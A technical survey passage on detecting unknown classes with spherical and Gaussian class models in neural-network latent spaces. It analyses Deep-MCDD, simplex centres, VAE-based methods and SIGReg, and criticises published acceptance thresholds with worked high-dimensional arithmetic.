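*A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description* (Blanco, Espejo and colleagues, 2025) fits several spheres to data that contain several groups but no labels. Earlier methods alternated between clustering the examples and fitting the spheres, which can end in a poor solution. This method combines both steps in one optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of example and sphere. A solver can then find the best arrangement exactly, though the computation is much harder. The method accepts a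 new input if it falls inside any sphere. It works on fixed features or a kernel, so it does not train a network.

Their objective adds $R_j^2$ for each sphere $j$ and $C$ for each unit of slack. A sphere with fewer than $1/C$ examples always shrinks to a point, because reducing $R_j^2$ lowers the objective by more than the added slack raises it. The same effect gives soft-boundary Deep-MCDD zero radii when $\nu$ is too large, since $1/C$ corresponds to $\nu N$. With either objective, it therefore makes sense to check small classes first.

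Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, return to labelled classes and a trainable network. Their method, IMHD-AD, is close to the soft-boundary version of Deep-MCDD, which they do not cite. It also gives each known class a sphere and penalises examples outside their own sphere or inside another. One improvement is that it averages the two penalties separately within each sphere:

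$$R_k^2+\frac{1}{\nu n_k^+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\max\{0,s_{ik}\}+\frac{1}{\mu n_k^-}\sum_{i:\,y_i\ne k}\max\{0,-s_{ik}\},\qquad s_{ik}=\|z_i-c_k\|^2-R_k^2.$$

$n_k^+$ is the number of examples in class $k$, and $n_k^-$ is the number in all other classes. Because $\nu$ is now a share of the class, a small class's radius no longer shrinks to zero just because the rest of the dataset is large.

IMHD-AD also avoids alternating updates, with a device from the single-sphere method of Yang, Huang and colleagues. Expanding the square gives

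$$s_{ik}=\|z_i\|^2+w_k^\top z_i+\beta_k,\qquad w_k=-2c_k,\quad \beta_k=\|c_k\|^2-R_k^2.$$

The centre and radius thus become the weights and bias of an ordinary linear layer, and gradient descent can train them with the rest of the network. The method fixes the length of every centre at 1 so that the radius can be computed from the bias. But the centres can coincide, so the objective has the same trivial solution as the soft-boundary version of Deep-MCDD whenever the network can output a constant vector of length 1.

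Yang, Wang and colleagues trained on two or three classes from each of three image collections and used the remaining classes as unknowns. IMHD-AD had the highest AUROC in 28 of 30 comparisons. With two known classes from CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 90.3%, compared with 70.0% for DeepMAD, which uses class labels but learns no radii, and 52.1% for Deep SVDD. The researchers computed an AUROC for each known class against everything else, including the other known classes, and averaged the results. This average differs from the AUROC of a single accept-or-reject score because it never compares inputs across spheres. The comparison also omits Deep-MCDD, so it doesn't show whether learned spheres beat learned Gaussians.

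A small experiment also tested how flexible the network should be. It used points in a plane, with four known classes and an arc-shaped unknown class close to one of them. A linear network largely preserved the original layout and kept the arc apart from the known classes. A deeper network shrank the average radius from 0.64 to 0.29 and classified 97.4% of the known points correctly, but it folded the arc towards the spheres, and its AUROC for detecting the unknown class was only 57.8%.

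## What keeps the classes apart, and whether they become Gaussian

A loss that only pulls each latent vector towards its class centre can be minimised easily by making all the centres coincide. Even if the centres stay apart, the pull can shrink a class almost to a point, leaving almost no spread for a Gaussian to describe. Some training objectives address both problems, and others only one.

### How classes merge

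The most direct way to train Gaussian classes is to maximise the likelihood of the latent vectors together with their labels. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026), in *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, tried this with free class means, free class probabilities and a free tied covariance. Apart from a constant, the loss for an example with label $y$ is

$$-\log\pi_y+\tfrac12(z-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_y)+\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|.$$

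When the vectors $z$ are fixed data, gradient descent on this loss recovers the usual maximum-likelihood estimates. Bolatov and colleagues added a small network to produce $z$ and trained it together with the Gaussian parameters on 20,000 synthetic points from three Gaussian classes. Two of the classes merged, and test accuracy was 66.6%, about what a classifier gets if it recognises one class and guesses between the other two. The determinant of the covariance fell to about $3\times10^{-10}$, which in two dimensions corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.004. Estimating the means and covariance from running averages over batches, instead of learning them by gradient descent, gave the same accuracy.

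The loss does not include the distance from an example to any other class's mean, so separating the classes does not lower it. If the classes overlap slightly, merging them can even give a lower loss. Suppose that 0.5% of the measurements of each of two gases look exactly like measurements of the other. A network maps identical inputs to the same point, so if the class means are apart, these measurements land near the wrong mean and add to the loss. Merging the means removes that part of the loss. The synthetic classes probably overlapped in this way, since the best model in the experiment still misclassified 0.6% of the test points.

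Deep-MCDD adds $1/\nu$ times the negative log posterior of the correct class to its pull term, which makes merging expensive. If five equally common gases all sit at one point, every posterior is 1/5 and the added cost is $\log 5/\nu$, or 1.61 at $\nu=1$. The two overlapping gases show how much this helps. Let both be equally common with a standard deviation of 1, let $r$ be the distance between their means, and write $a=r^2/2$. The average loss is

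$$0.005\,a+\frac1\nu\Big[0.995\log(1+e^{-a})+0.005\log(1+e^{a})\Big].$$

The first term is the pull on the misplaced measurements. The loss is lowest with the means about 3.0 apart at $\nu=1$ and about 2.4 apart at $\nu=10$. From $\nu=99$ upwards, it is lowest at $a=0$, where the two gases have merged. Lee, Yu and Yu found that values of $\nu$ above about 100 failed on the gas data. The two thresholds are this close partly by chance, since their data had five classes and an unknown amount of overlap, but merging plausibly explains the failure. Likelihood training with a fixed variance corresponds to an infinite $\nu$, for which any overlap favours merging.

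Classes don't always merge in practice, even without a posterior term. Chudasama, Surisetty and colleagues (2024) trained a version of *DNN-GDITD*, their method for tables in which some classes are rare, on five gases using only the Deep-MCDD pull term. This version classified 94.7% of the measurements of the known gases correctly, so it can't have merged two large classes. It was much worse than the full method at detecting the sixth gas, with an AUPR of 77.4% against 97.2%. Training alternated between updating the network and updating the means, which may have slowed any drift of the means towards each other.

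### Centres that cannot move

Bolatov and colleagues prevented merging by fixing the class means at the vertices of a regular simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart (an equilateral triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four). They set the distance between means to 6 and gave all classes a single learned variance $\sigma^2$, which started at 1. On the synthetic data, test accuracy rose to 99.4%. This run lasted only three passes through the data, while the run in which the means merged lasted 100, so the two are not strictly comparable, but fixed means cannot merge however long training continues.

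The restriction barely reduced accuracy on photographs. With a small convolutional network, the fixed means gave 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and softmax gave 89.1%. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the fixed means gave 96.35% on CIFAR-10 and 80.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.30% and 80.9% for softmax. Replacing the single variance with a full covariance matrix lowered the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 65.2% to 59.6%. The network can apparently adapt its latent vectors to spherical classes, and the extra parameters make training harder.

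Fixing the means keeps the classes from merging, but it does not remove all degenerate solutions, contrary to what Bolatov and colleagues state. If the network is flexible enough to place every training vector exactly on its class mean, the likelihood still grows without limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero, as it would in Deep-MCDD without the lower limit on $\sigma_k$. The classes stay apart even then, so accuracy need not suffer.

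A shrinking variance also does no harm to a detector that ranks inputs by their distance from the nearest mean, because a shared variance rescales every distance equally. It does cause problems when an engineer uses the fitted Gaussian to decide how far a class extends, because the variance describes memorised training examples, and new members of the class will usually lie farther from the mean than those examples. A lower limit on $\sigma$ would not make the fitted variance more accurate.

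With fixed means, likelihood training amounts to least-squares regression. For any variance, the best output for an input $x$ is the average of the class means weighted by the true class probabilities:

$$f(x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,\mu_k.$$

An input that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes therefore lands halfway between their means, 3 units from each. On known data, the ideal latent vector contains only the posterior. How well such a network rejects unknown classes depends on where it maps inputs unlike its training data, but Bolatov and colleagues measured only accuracy. One of their datasets, CLINC150, is a collection of user requests designed partly for detecting out-of-scope requests, but they used it only for classification.

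### Neural collapse and the choice of centres

Ordinary softmax training tends towards the same arrangement. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern they called neural collapse. Late in training, the latent vectors of each class gather at the class mean, and the means approach the vertices of a simplex. The softmax weight vectors line up with the means, so the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean. Bolatov and colleagues present their method as imposing this arrangement from the start, which may be why its accuracy is so close to softmax's.

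Complete neural collapse would be ideal for separating the training data, but it would reduce every class to a single point, leaving no Gaussians. Real networks do not collapse completely. For example, the ImageNet features that Müller and Hein measured still varied widely in length within each class.

The simplex is also the arrangement that keeps centres of equal length as far apart as possible. Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ have length 1. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

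$$0\le\Big\|\sum_k\mu_k\Big\|^2=K+\sum_{j\ne k}\mu_j^\top\mu_k.$$

The average inner product between different centres is therefore at least $-1/(K-1)$, and in any arrangement at least one pair is at least this close. In a simplex every pair has exactly this inner product. Pang, Du and Zhu used simplex centres in 2018 in their Max-Mahalanobis networks, which model the latent vectors as Gaussians whose means are as far apart as possible in Mahalanobis distance. Their classification loss used the posterior, whereas Bolatov and colleagues used the likelihood.

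The angle between two simplex centres is about 96° with ten classes and 90.6° with 100, so placing the centres at right angles is almost as good and much simpler. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) does this in a latent space with one dimension per class, putting the centre of class $k$ at a distance of 10 along the $k$-th coordinate axis. These centres also form a regular simplex, with every pair 14.1 apart, but it is not centred at the origin.

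### Class Anchor Clustering

Writing $d_k=\|z-c_k\|$ for the distance to centre $k$, the loss of Miller and colleagues is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{d_y-d_j}\Big)+\lambda\,d_y,\qquad\lambda=0.1.$$

The first part of the loss is the negative logarithm of a softmax over negative distances, and the second pulls each example towards the centre of its class. Deep-MCDD combines the same two parts, but this loss does not square the distances. By Bayes' rule, its softmax is the posterior for class densities proportional to $e^{-d_k}$, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians. The pull has the same strength at every distance, so a mislabelled training example far from its centre has less influence than it would if the distance were squared.

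Miller and colleagues trained networks with each part of the loss separately, always with the fixed centres.

| Training loss | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull only | 88.8% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Softmax part only | 83.3% | 73.9% | 71.7% |
| Both | 94.2% | 80.3% | 77.2% |

*AUROC for detecting held-out classes.*

The version with only the pull term is close to what Bolatov and colleagues trained, apart from the square and the learned variance. Its results suggest that fixed centres alone give reasonable detection, and that adding a term comparing the classes improves it by two to five points.

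Even after training with the full loss, the distances of known and unknown CIFAR-10 images to the nearest centre overlapped heavily. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.95 after ordinary training and 0.87 after training with the full loss.

To score an input, Miller and colleagues multiply each distance by one minus the corresponding softmax value $p_k$ and take the smallest product:

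$$\min_k\,d_k(1-p_k).$$

They reject inputs with a high score because they expect inputs farther from the centres to score higher. Because of the weighting, this does not always hold. With six known classes, a latent vector at $(30,0,0,0,0,0)$ is 20 units from the first centre and 31.6 from the others, but its softmax value for the first class is so close to 1 that it scores only 0.0009. The midpoint between the first two centres is 7.1 units from each, yet it scores 3.6. A detector that used plain distance would reject the far point first.

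It is unclear whether fixed centres detect unknown classes better than learned ones. In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, fixed centres raised AUROC from 79.1% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 77.2% on TinyImageNet, but lowered it from 94.6% to 94.2% on house numbers. The advantage grew with the number of classes, perhaps because each batch then contains fewer examples of each class from which to learn its centre. The learned centres needed an added cross-entropy loss to train stably.

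Feng, Jin and Wang (2024), in *CASE*, argue for learned centres because fixed ones cannot reflect the similarity between classes. If the centres form a simplex, for example, the deer centre is as far from the horse centre as from the lorry centre. Their method learns centres of length 1 and adds a loss term to push them apart. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, its false positive rate on unknown images at a 95% TPR was 5.1 percentage points lower than that of an earlier method with fixed, evenly spaced centres, and its AUROC was 1.2 points higher. The rest of the training loss also differed, so the centres may not account for the whole gain.

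### Classes on a sphere and classes inside one

Feng and colleagues also scale the latent vectors to length 1, which puts every input on the surface of one sphere around the origin. Several other methods do the same, and their descriptions are easy to confuse with Deep-MCDD's. In Deep-MCDD, each class fills the inside of its own sphere, whereas in the unit-length methods each class occupies a patch of the shared surface. For example, the points on the unit sphere within a distance of 0.5 of a class centre form a cap that extends 29° from the centre in every direction.

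CIDER, which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known method of this type. One term of its loss gathers each class around its centre, and another spreads the centres over the sphere. Bahavan and colleagues found a common structure in four similar losses. Each splits into an alignment term, which pulls an example towards its own class, and a uniformity term, which spreads the latent vectors out. In the simplest version with class centres, the loss is

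$$\underbrace{\frac{\|z-\mu_y\|^2}{2\tau}}_{\text{alignment}}+\underbrace{\log\sum_j\exp\Big(-\frac{\|z-\mu_j\|^2}{2\tau}\Big)}_{\text{uniformity}}.$$

This sum is the negative log posterior for Gaussian classes with variance $\tau$, so it matches Deep-MCDD's posterior term without the separate pull. Latent vectors all have length 1, so they can't drift away without limit, but they can still lie far from their class centre. If two centres are at opposite poles and $\tau=0.1$, a vector 60° from its own pole has squared distances of 1 and 3 from them, which gives a posterior of 0.99995. Moving the vector closer would hardly reduce the loss.

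Only the alignment term depends on the labels, so label smoothing, which replaces a fully certain training label with a slightly uncertain one, weakens the pull and leaves the uniformity term unchanged. Bahavan and colleagues use this to adjust the pull for each example. They smooth the label more heavily when the example's own class already stands out from its closest competitor.

Their procedure uses unit-length vectors only in the first stage of training. An extra set of layers produces these vectors, and the researchers discard those layers afterward. The detector scores the vectors from the layers underneath, which can have any length. The sphere therefore affects what the network learns, but the acceptance regions are not regions of its surface.

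### Why the pull does not make a class Gaussian

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from which Lee, Yu and Yu derive their pull term has two parts. With $P_k$ as the distribution of a class's latent vectors and $\mathcal N_k$ as its Gaussian, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,\mathcal N_k)=-H(P_k)-\mathbb E_{P_k}\big[\log\mathcal N_k\big].$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Lee, Yu and Yu represent $P_k$ by a spike at each training vector and treat its entropy as a constant, $\log N_k$. The remaining term, the average negative log-density, is the pull term.

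A set of spikes has the same entropy whether they lie a metre or a micrometre apart. The entropy of a continuous cloud of latent vectors does depend on its width, and training can change that width. Suppose that the vectors of a class already form an isotropic Gaussian around the right mean, with standard deviation $s$, while the model's standard deviation is $\sigma$. The true divergence and the average pull term are

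$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac d2\Big(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}-1-\log\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad \text{pull}=\frac{d\,s^2}{2\sigma^2}+d\log\sigma.$$

With 128 dimensions and $\sigma=1$, they behave very differently as the cloud shrinks.

| Actual standard deviation $s$ | Average pull term | True divergence from the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 103 |
| 1 | 64 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 231 |

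The divergence is lowest when the feature vectors of a class have the same spread as the model Gaussian, but the pull term keeps decreasing until every vector equals the class mean. The pull term therefore makes classes compact without pushing them toward a Gaussian spread. The entropy missing from the pull term plays the same role as the volume term that Deep SVDD leaves out.

*Deep Representation Learning with an Information-theoretic Loss* (2021) describes Deep-MCDD training as minimising the deviation within each class. This description fits the pull term, but the formula printed in the same paper contains only the posterior term.

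Each $\sigma_k$ has a lower limit of 1. For a given cloud, the pull term is lowest at $\sigma=s$, so if the class becomes so compact that $s$ falls below 1, the best permitted value is $\sigma=1$. If this happens to every class, all the deviations equal 1, and Deep-MCDD becomes a nearest-mean classifier with spheres of equal size.

The limit also fails to secure the triangle inequality for $D_k$, because the constant $d\log\sigma$ makes up for the squared distance only when points are close together. Take three points on a line, each a step $t$ from the next. The inequality requires

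$$\frac{(2t)^2}{2\sigma^2}+d\log\sigma\;\le\;2\Big(\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2}+d\log\sigma\Big),$$

which fails as soon as $t^2>\sigma^2 d\log\sigma$. With 128 dimensions and $\sigma=2$, this happens for steps longer than about 19. At $\sigma=1$ the constant is zero, and the inequality fails for every step.

Chudasama and colleagues also object to the spikes because they ignore the distances between latent vectors, and because a continuous distribution gives any single vector a probability of zero. This is close to the entropy problem. They also argue that each vector of a rare class gets too high a probability, because the class's probability is divided among few spikes. That is true of the derivation, but the final Deep-MCDD loss averages over all training examples, so a rare class has less influence than a common one.

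Their own method keeps the same pull term, so it has the same problem. Their loss also contains $\log\!\big(1+(\sigma_k-D_k)^2\big)$, which is lowest on a surface around the class mean rather than at the mean. This term could in principle keep a class from collapsing onto its mean. However, the two terms have equal weight in the experiments, and at equal weight the log term never falls faster than the pull term rises as $D_k$ grows. The sum of the two is therefore still lowest at the smallest possible $D_k$.

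A detector doesn't always need Gaussian classes. If all classes have the same spherical shape and width, ranking inputs by density is the same as ranking them by distance from the nearest mean, even if the classes aren't Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters more when classes have different widths, because the detector then compares densities between classes. It also matters when a threshold comes from the Gaussian formula instead of held-out data.

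### Training objectives that control the spread

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each input and then reconstructs it. Its encoder describes an input by a small Gaussian, with a mean $m_j$ and a variance $s_j^2$ in each latent dimension, and its decoder works from a random draw. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition*, gave each known class a target Gaussian with a learned mean $\mu_k$ and a variance of 1. They minimise the sum

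$$\mathcal L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{classification}},$$

where $\lambda=100$ and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. For an example of class $k$, the divergence in the latent space is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}=\frac12\sum_j\Big[(m_j-\mu_{kj})^2+s_j^2-1-\log s_j^2\Big].$$

The term $-\log s_j^2$ penalizes small variances, which the Deep-MCDD pull does not. Shrinking the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 in all 32 latent dimensions would add about 58 to the KL divergence. Because the KL divergence is convex, the divergence of a whole class from its target is at most the average over its examples, so a low average guarantees that random draws from the class are nearly Gaussian. In practice, the reconstruction loss works against a perfect match, because the decoder could not distinguish two members of a class if both had exactly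 the same latent distribution.

After training, Sun and colleagues fit a new mean and variance in each dimension to the correctly classified training examples of each class. For a new input, let $u_j$ be the number of standard deviations between its latent vector and the class mean in dimension $j$. With $Z$ as a standard Gaussian variable, they compute

$$P_k(z)=1-\prod_j\Pr\big(|Z|\le u_j\big).$$

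The system rejects an input if $P_k$ is below 0.5 for every class, or if the input's reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on the training examples.

The product makes this rule lenient. If the latent vector matches the class mean in just one dimension, one factor is zero and $P_k$ is 1, however far off the vector is in the other 31. Any vector within 0.67 standard deviations of the mean in a single dimension passes. If a vector is equally far off in all dimensions, the rule rejects it only when that distance exceeds 2.3 standard deviations. The rule can still catch unknown inputs if the fitted variances are small enough that the inputs fall far outside every class in every dimension.

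Sun and colleagues report the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, including the unknown class, and averages the results. With six known and four unknown classes, their method scored 0.837 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.768 for softmax. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.655, compared with 0.600 for softmax and 0.700 for a competing method. Its accuracy on known CIFAR-10 images was 91.2%, the same as an ordinary network's.

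The Gaussians alone do not explain the improvement. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, using them for rejection in a plain VAE made no visible difference. They helped only in a VAE with ladder connections, which pass information between matching layers of the encoder and decoder. Reconstruction error alone gave the worst results, but adding it to the full method improved results slightly.

*Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a method can separate classes without making them Gaussian, and vice versa. The researchers replaced the KL term with a second network that learns to distinguish latent vectors from Gaussian samples, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. They plotted handwritten digits in two dimensions for three designs. One produced separate classes that were not Gaussian, and another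 produced Gaussian classes that overlapped heavily. The third matched a single standard Gaussian first, then shifted each example by an amount that depended on its predicted class. Its classes were both separate and Gaussian in the plots, and it had the highest F1 scores of the three when the researchers added letters as unknown classes.

### A direct test for Gaussian features

An encoder can also learn to pass a statistical test for Gaussian data. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, introduced such a method, called SIGReg, for training without labels. Their network learns to give different views of the same image, such as two crops, similar latent vectors. SIGReg prevents the trivial solution in which all images get the same vector. It projects a batch of latent vectors onto many random directions $a_i$ and compares each set of projections with a standard Gaussian:

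$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\int w(t)\,\big|\varphi_i(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,dt.$$

Here $M$ is the number of directions, $w$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite, and $\varphi_i(t)$ is the average of $e^{\mathrm i t a_i^\top z}$ over the batch. For standard Gaussian projections, this average approaches $e^{-t^2/2}$. If the projections in every direction are standard Gaussian, the latent vectors form an isotropic Gaussian. SIGReg penalises vectors that are too close together as well as too far apart, unlike a loss that only pulls them together.

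Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because they proved that an isotropic Gaussian minimises prediction error when the later task is unknown. The target is a single Gaussian for all images, which is incompatible with well-separated classes because a mixture of distant Gaussians is not Gaussian. A researcher who wanted one Gaussian per class could apply the same test to the differences $z-\mu_y$.

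Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the test is weak at common batch sizes. They confined batches of 256 vectors to a subspace of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted the vectors to make SIGReg as small as possible. The test accepted every batch that spanned only 48 dimensions and 90% of those spanning only 32. Using more directions did not help. With 1,024 vectors per batch, the test rejected the batches that spanned 48 dimensions.

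The reason is sampling noise. If the vectors span only $r$ of $d$ dimensions but keep the same total variance, the variance of their projections differs from one direction to another. Across random directions, these differences have a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)},$$

which is 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. Estimating the variance from a batch of $n$ Gaussian values introduces noise with a variance of about $2/n$, or 0.008 for 256 vectors and 0.002 for 1,024. The problem would be worse with a separate test for each class. With ten classes, a batch of 256 contains only about 26 examples of each, and the noise rises to 0.08. That exceeds even the 0.03 expected when half of the dimensions are missing.

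Das and Chaudhari constructed these batches to pass the test, so the experiment does not show that training produces them. But the features of trained LeJEPA networks were far from isotropic. Das and Chaudhari attribute this partly to the other half of the loss, which makes the latent vectors of different views of the same image similar. These vectors differ more when the image is ambiguous, and shortening them reduces the penalty. In an isotropic Gaussian, by contrast, a vector's length is independent of its direction.

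They then replaced SIGReg with separate terms for the lengths, the directions and the independence of the two. This raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features from 78.9% to 80.0% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Dropping the independence term raised it to 81.0%, so the most Gaussian features were not the best ones for linear classification.

Unfamiliar images also tended to get short vectors. With a refined version of the method, rejecting images by length alone gave an AUROC of 80% to 95% for galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. A score based on the density of the target Gaussian would wrongly have treated the shortest vectors as the most familiar, because that density is highest at the origin. In 256 dimensions, vectors from a standard Gaussian have lengths of about 16, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A vector of length 10 is therefore extremely unusual, even though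 the density there is higher than at almost any vector drawn from the Gaussian.

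## Where a class ends: boundaries, radii and thresholds

A trained Gaussian has a centre and a spread but no edge, because its density is positive everywhere. To reject inputs as unknown, an engineer has to derive a cutoff radius from the spread. The right radius depends strongly on the number of latent dimensions, which some published rules ignore.

### Two surfaces with one name

Papers on this subject use "decision boundary" for both the surface between two classes, where the label changes, and the edge of an acceptance region, outside which inputs are rejected. Lee, Yu and Yu contrast the linear boundary of softmax, which lies between classes, with the spherical boundary of Deep-MCDD, which is the edge of an acceptance region.

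For an isotropic Gaussian, the edge is always a sphere. With $D_k$ as the negative log-density that Deep-MCDD uses, a class accepts an input if $D_k\le t$ for some threshold $t$, which means

$$\|z-\mu_k\|^2\le 2\sigma_k^2\,(t-d\log\sigma_k).$$

The right-hand side is the squared radius. If it is negative, the class accepts nothing.

The surface between two classes lies where $D_1=D_2$, if the biases are equal. The terms in $\|z\|^2$ cancel only if the variances are equal, so the surface is a plane in that case and a sphere otherwise. Take two classes in two dimensions, with centres $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$ and standard deviations 1 and 2. Setting $D_1=D_2$ gives

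$$\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}=\frac{(x-4)^2+y^2}{8}+2\log 2,$$

and collecting terms gives

$$\Big(x+\frac43\Big)^2+y^2\approx 10.81.$$

The boundary is a circle centred at $(-1.33,0)$ with a radius of about 3.29. It surrounds the narrow class but is not centred on the class mean. Every point outside the circle gets the label of the wide class, however far away it is.

With $t=3$, the acceptance regions are two other circles, one of radius 2.45 around $(0,0)$ and one of radius 3.59 around $(4,0)$.

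| Latent vector | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Label | Accepted at $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3.4 | narrow class | yes |
| (2.2, 0) | 2.4 | 1.8 | wide class | yes |
| (−3, 0) | 4.5 | 7.5 | narrow class | no |
| (−6, 0) | 18 | 13.9 | wide class | no |

The last point is 6 units from the narrow class and 10 from the wide one, but it gets the wide class's label. This does no harm as long as the system also checks whether the point lies inside that class's boundary.

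Confusing the two surfaces can lead to wrong explanations of results. Chudasama and colleagues observe that methods with spherical boundaries detected unknown classes better than methods with linear ones, and they count the post hoc Mahalanobis score among the linear methods. Its surfaces between classes are flat because the classes share a covariance, but the edges of its acceptance regions are ellipsoids. These edges are closed, as Deep-MCDD's are, so closed edges can't explain why Deep-MCDD detects unknown classes better. The way its latent space is trained is a more likely cause.

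### How far members lie from their own centre

In one dimension, 68% of a Gaussian class lies within one standard deviation of the mean. This familiar figure is badly misleading in a latent space. The squared distance of a member from its class centre, divided by the variance, is a sum of $d$ squared standard Gaussian variables:

$$q=\frac{\|z-\mu_k\|^2}{\sigma_k^2}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}u_j^2.$$

$q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. In 128 dimensions, the mean is 128 and the standard deviation is 16.

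| Latent dimensions | Members within one deviation of the centre | Root-mean-square distance, in deviations | Radius that holds 95% of members, in deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 1 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 39% | 1.4 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.2 | 4.28 |
| 128 | fewer than 1 in $10^{108}$ | 11.3 | 12.5 |

The density is highest at the centre, but the volume near the centre is tiny, so few members lie there. In 128 dimensions, about 95% of members lie in a shell between 9.9 and 12.7 standard deviations from the centre. The radius that contains 95% of members is the square root of the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 128 degrees of freedom. That percentile is about 155, so the radius is $\sqrt{155}\approx12.5$ standard deviations.

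### One threshold or one for each class

Deep-MCDD compares the highest density with a single threshold, which can treat classes of different widths very unequally. Suppose two equally common classes in 128 dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Accepting 95% of the narrow class requires a threshold of $t\approx77.7$ on $D_k$. For the wide class, $D_k=128\log2\approx88.7$ even at the centre, where it is lowest, so the same threshold rejects the whole class.

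To accept 95% of the two classes together, the threshold must rise to about 163. The detector then accepts 90% of the wide class and nearly all of the narrow one, whose sphere now extends to 18.1 deviations instead of 12.5. This would still be a good trade-off if unknown inputs were spread evenly over the latent space, because the enlarged narrow sphere has far less volume than the wide one, but it is a bad one if unknown inputs tend to resemble the narrow class.

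*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that labels each pixel in microscope images of mouse liver as healthy tissue or one of several known types of damage. A Mahalanobis score with a tied covariance flags anything else. Typical scores differed strongly between classes, so each class has its own threshold, taken from its own scores. The system put 93.9% of known findings and 89.4% of unknown ones in the right category. It labelled only 0.16% of damaged tissue as healthy, though that figure doesn't count confusion between types of damage.

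### Three published rules

The simplest rules set the radius to a fixed number of standard deviations. In *MAD-OOD*, Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2025) model each malware family as a spherical Gaussian and compute a z-score for a new file against each family's centre. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and its mean. Their system's first stage treats a file as known if at least one z-score lies between −1 and 1.

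Even in one dimension, this range excludes 32% of a family's own members. In more dimensions, the share excluded depends on what the z-score standardises, which the paper defines only loosely. If the z-score is the distance from the centre divided by the family's standard deviation, practically every member fails in 128 dimensions. If it compares that distance with the members' average distance, about 32% fail again, half of them because they are unusually close to the centre. A member that fails for its own family may still pass by falling within another family's range. The result also goes into a second network that makes the final decision, so some of these errors may not reach the output.

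A rule based on the distances themselves adapts to the dimension. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, identify drones by their radio signals. They measure the Mahalanobis distances of each class's members from the class mean and set the class's threshold at

$$\tau_k=\text{mean distance}+3\times\text{standard deviation of the distances}.$$

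For a Gaussian class in 128 dimensions, members' distances from the class mean average 11.29, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A threshold three standard deviations above that average is 13.4, which accepts about 99.8% of members. In one dimension, where the distances are far from normally distributed, the same rule accepts 99.1%.

Liu and colleagues call this a 99.7% boundary, assuming the distances are roughly normal, but that figure counts both tails of a normal distribution and the rule rejects only at the far end. They caution that the assumption may not hold in more complex radio environments. The rule doesn't depend much on it, though, because by Cantelli's inequality no distribution has more than 10% of its values three or more standard deviations above its mean. The greater risk is that the mean and standard deviation come from training data, where distances are too small because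 half the weight in the network's training loss goes to making classes compact.

DNN-GDITD, the method of Chudasama and colleagues, treats the standard deviation as the radius of the class. Deep-MCDD invites this reading, since Lee, Yu and Yu describe $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ as replacing the centre and radius of the earlier spheres. But Chudasama and colleagues compare $\sigma_k$ with $D_k$, which is a log-density and not a distance. They accept an input if, for some class,

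$$\sigma_k-D_k(x)\ge0.$$

A typical Gaussian member has $\|z-\mu_k\|^2=d\sigma_k^2$, so its $D_k$ is $d/2+d\log\sigma_k$. In the 128 dimensions that they use, the member passes only if

$$\sigma_k\ge 64+128\log\sigma_k.$$

This holds for $\sigma_k$ below about 0.61, and again above about 940. A small change in the deviation has a drastic effect.

| Standard deviation $\sigma_k$ | Radius of the accepted sphere, in deviations | Gaussian members accepted |
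|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.3 | practically all |
| 0.5 | 13.4 | 99.8% |
| 0.6 | 11.5 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 9.6 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.4 | practically none |

When $\sigma_k$ is between about 1.01 and 866, the rule rejects even the class centre, because $D_k$ and $\sigma_k$ have mismatched units. If the network doubled all its latent vectors, $\sigma_k$ would double, while $D_k$ would rise by 88.7 for every input. The rule would then give different results, even though the classes would be as well separated as before.

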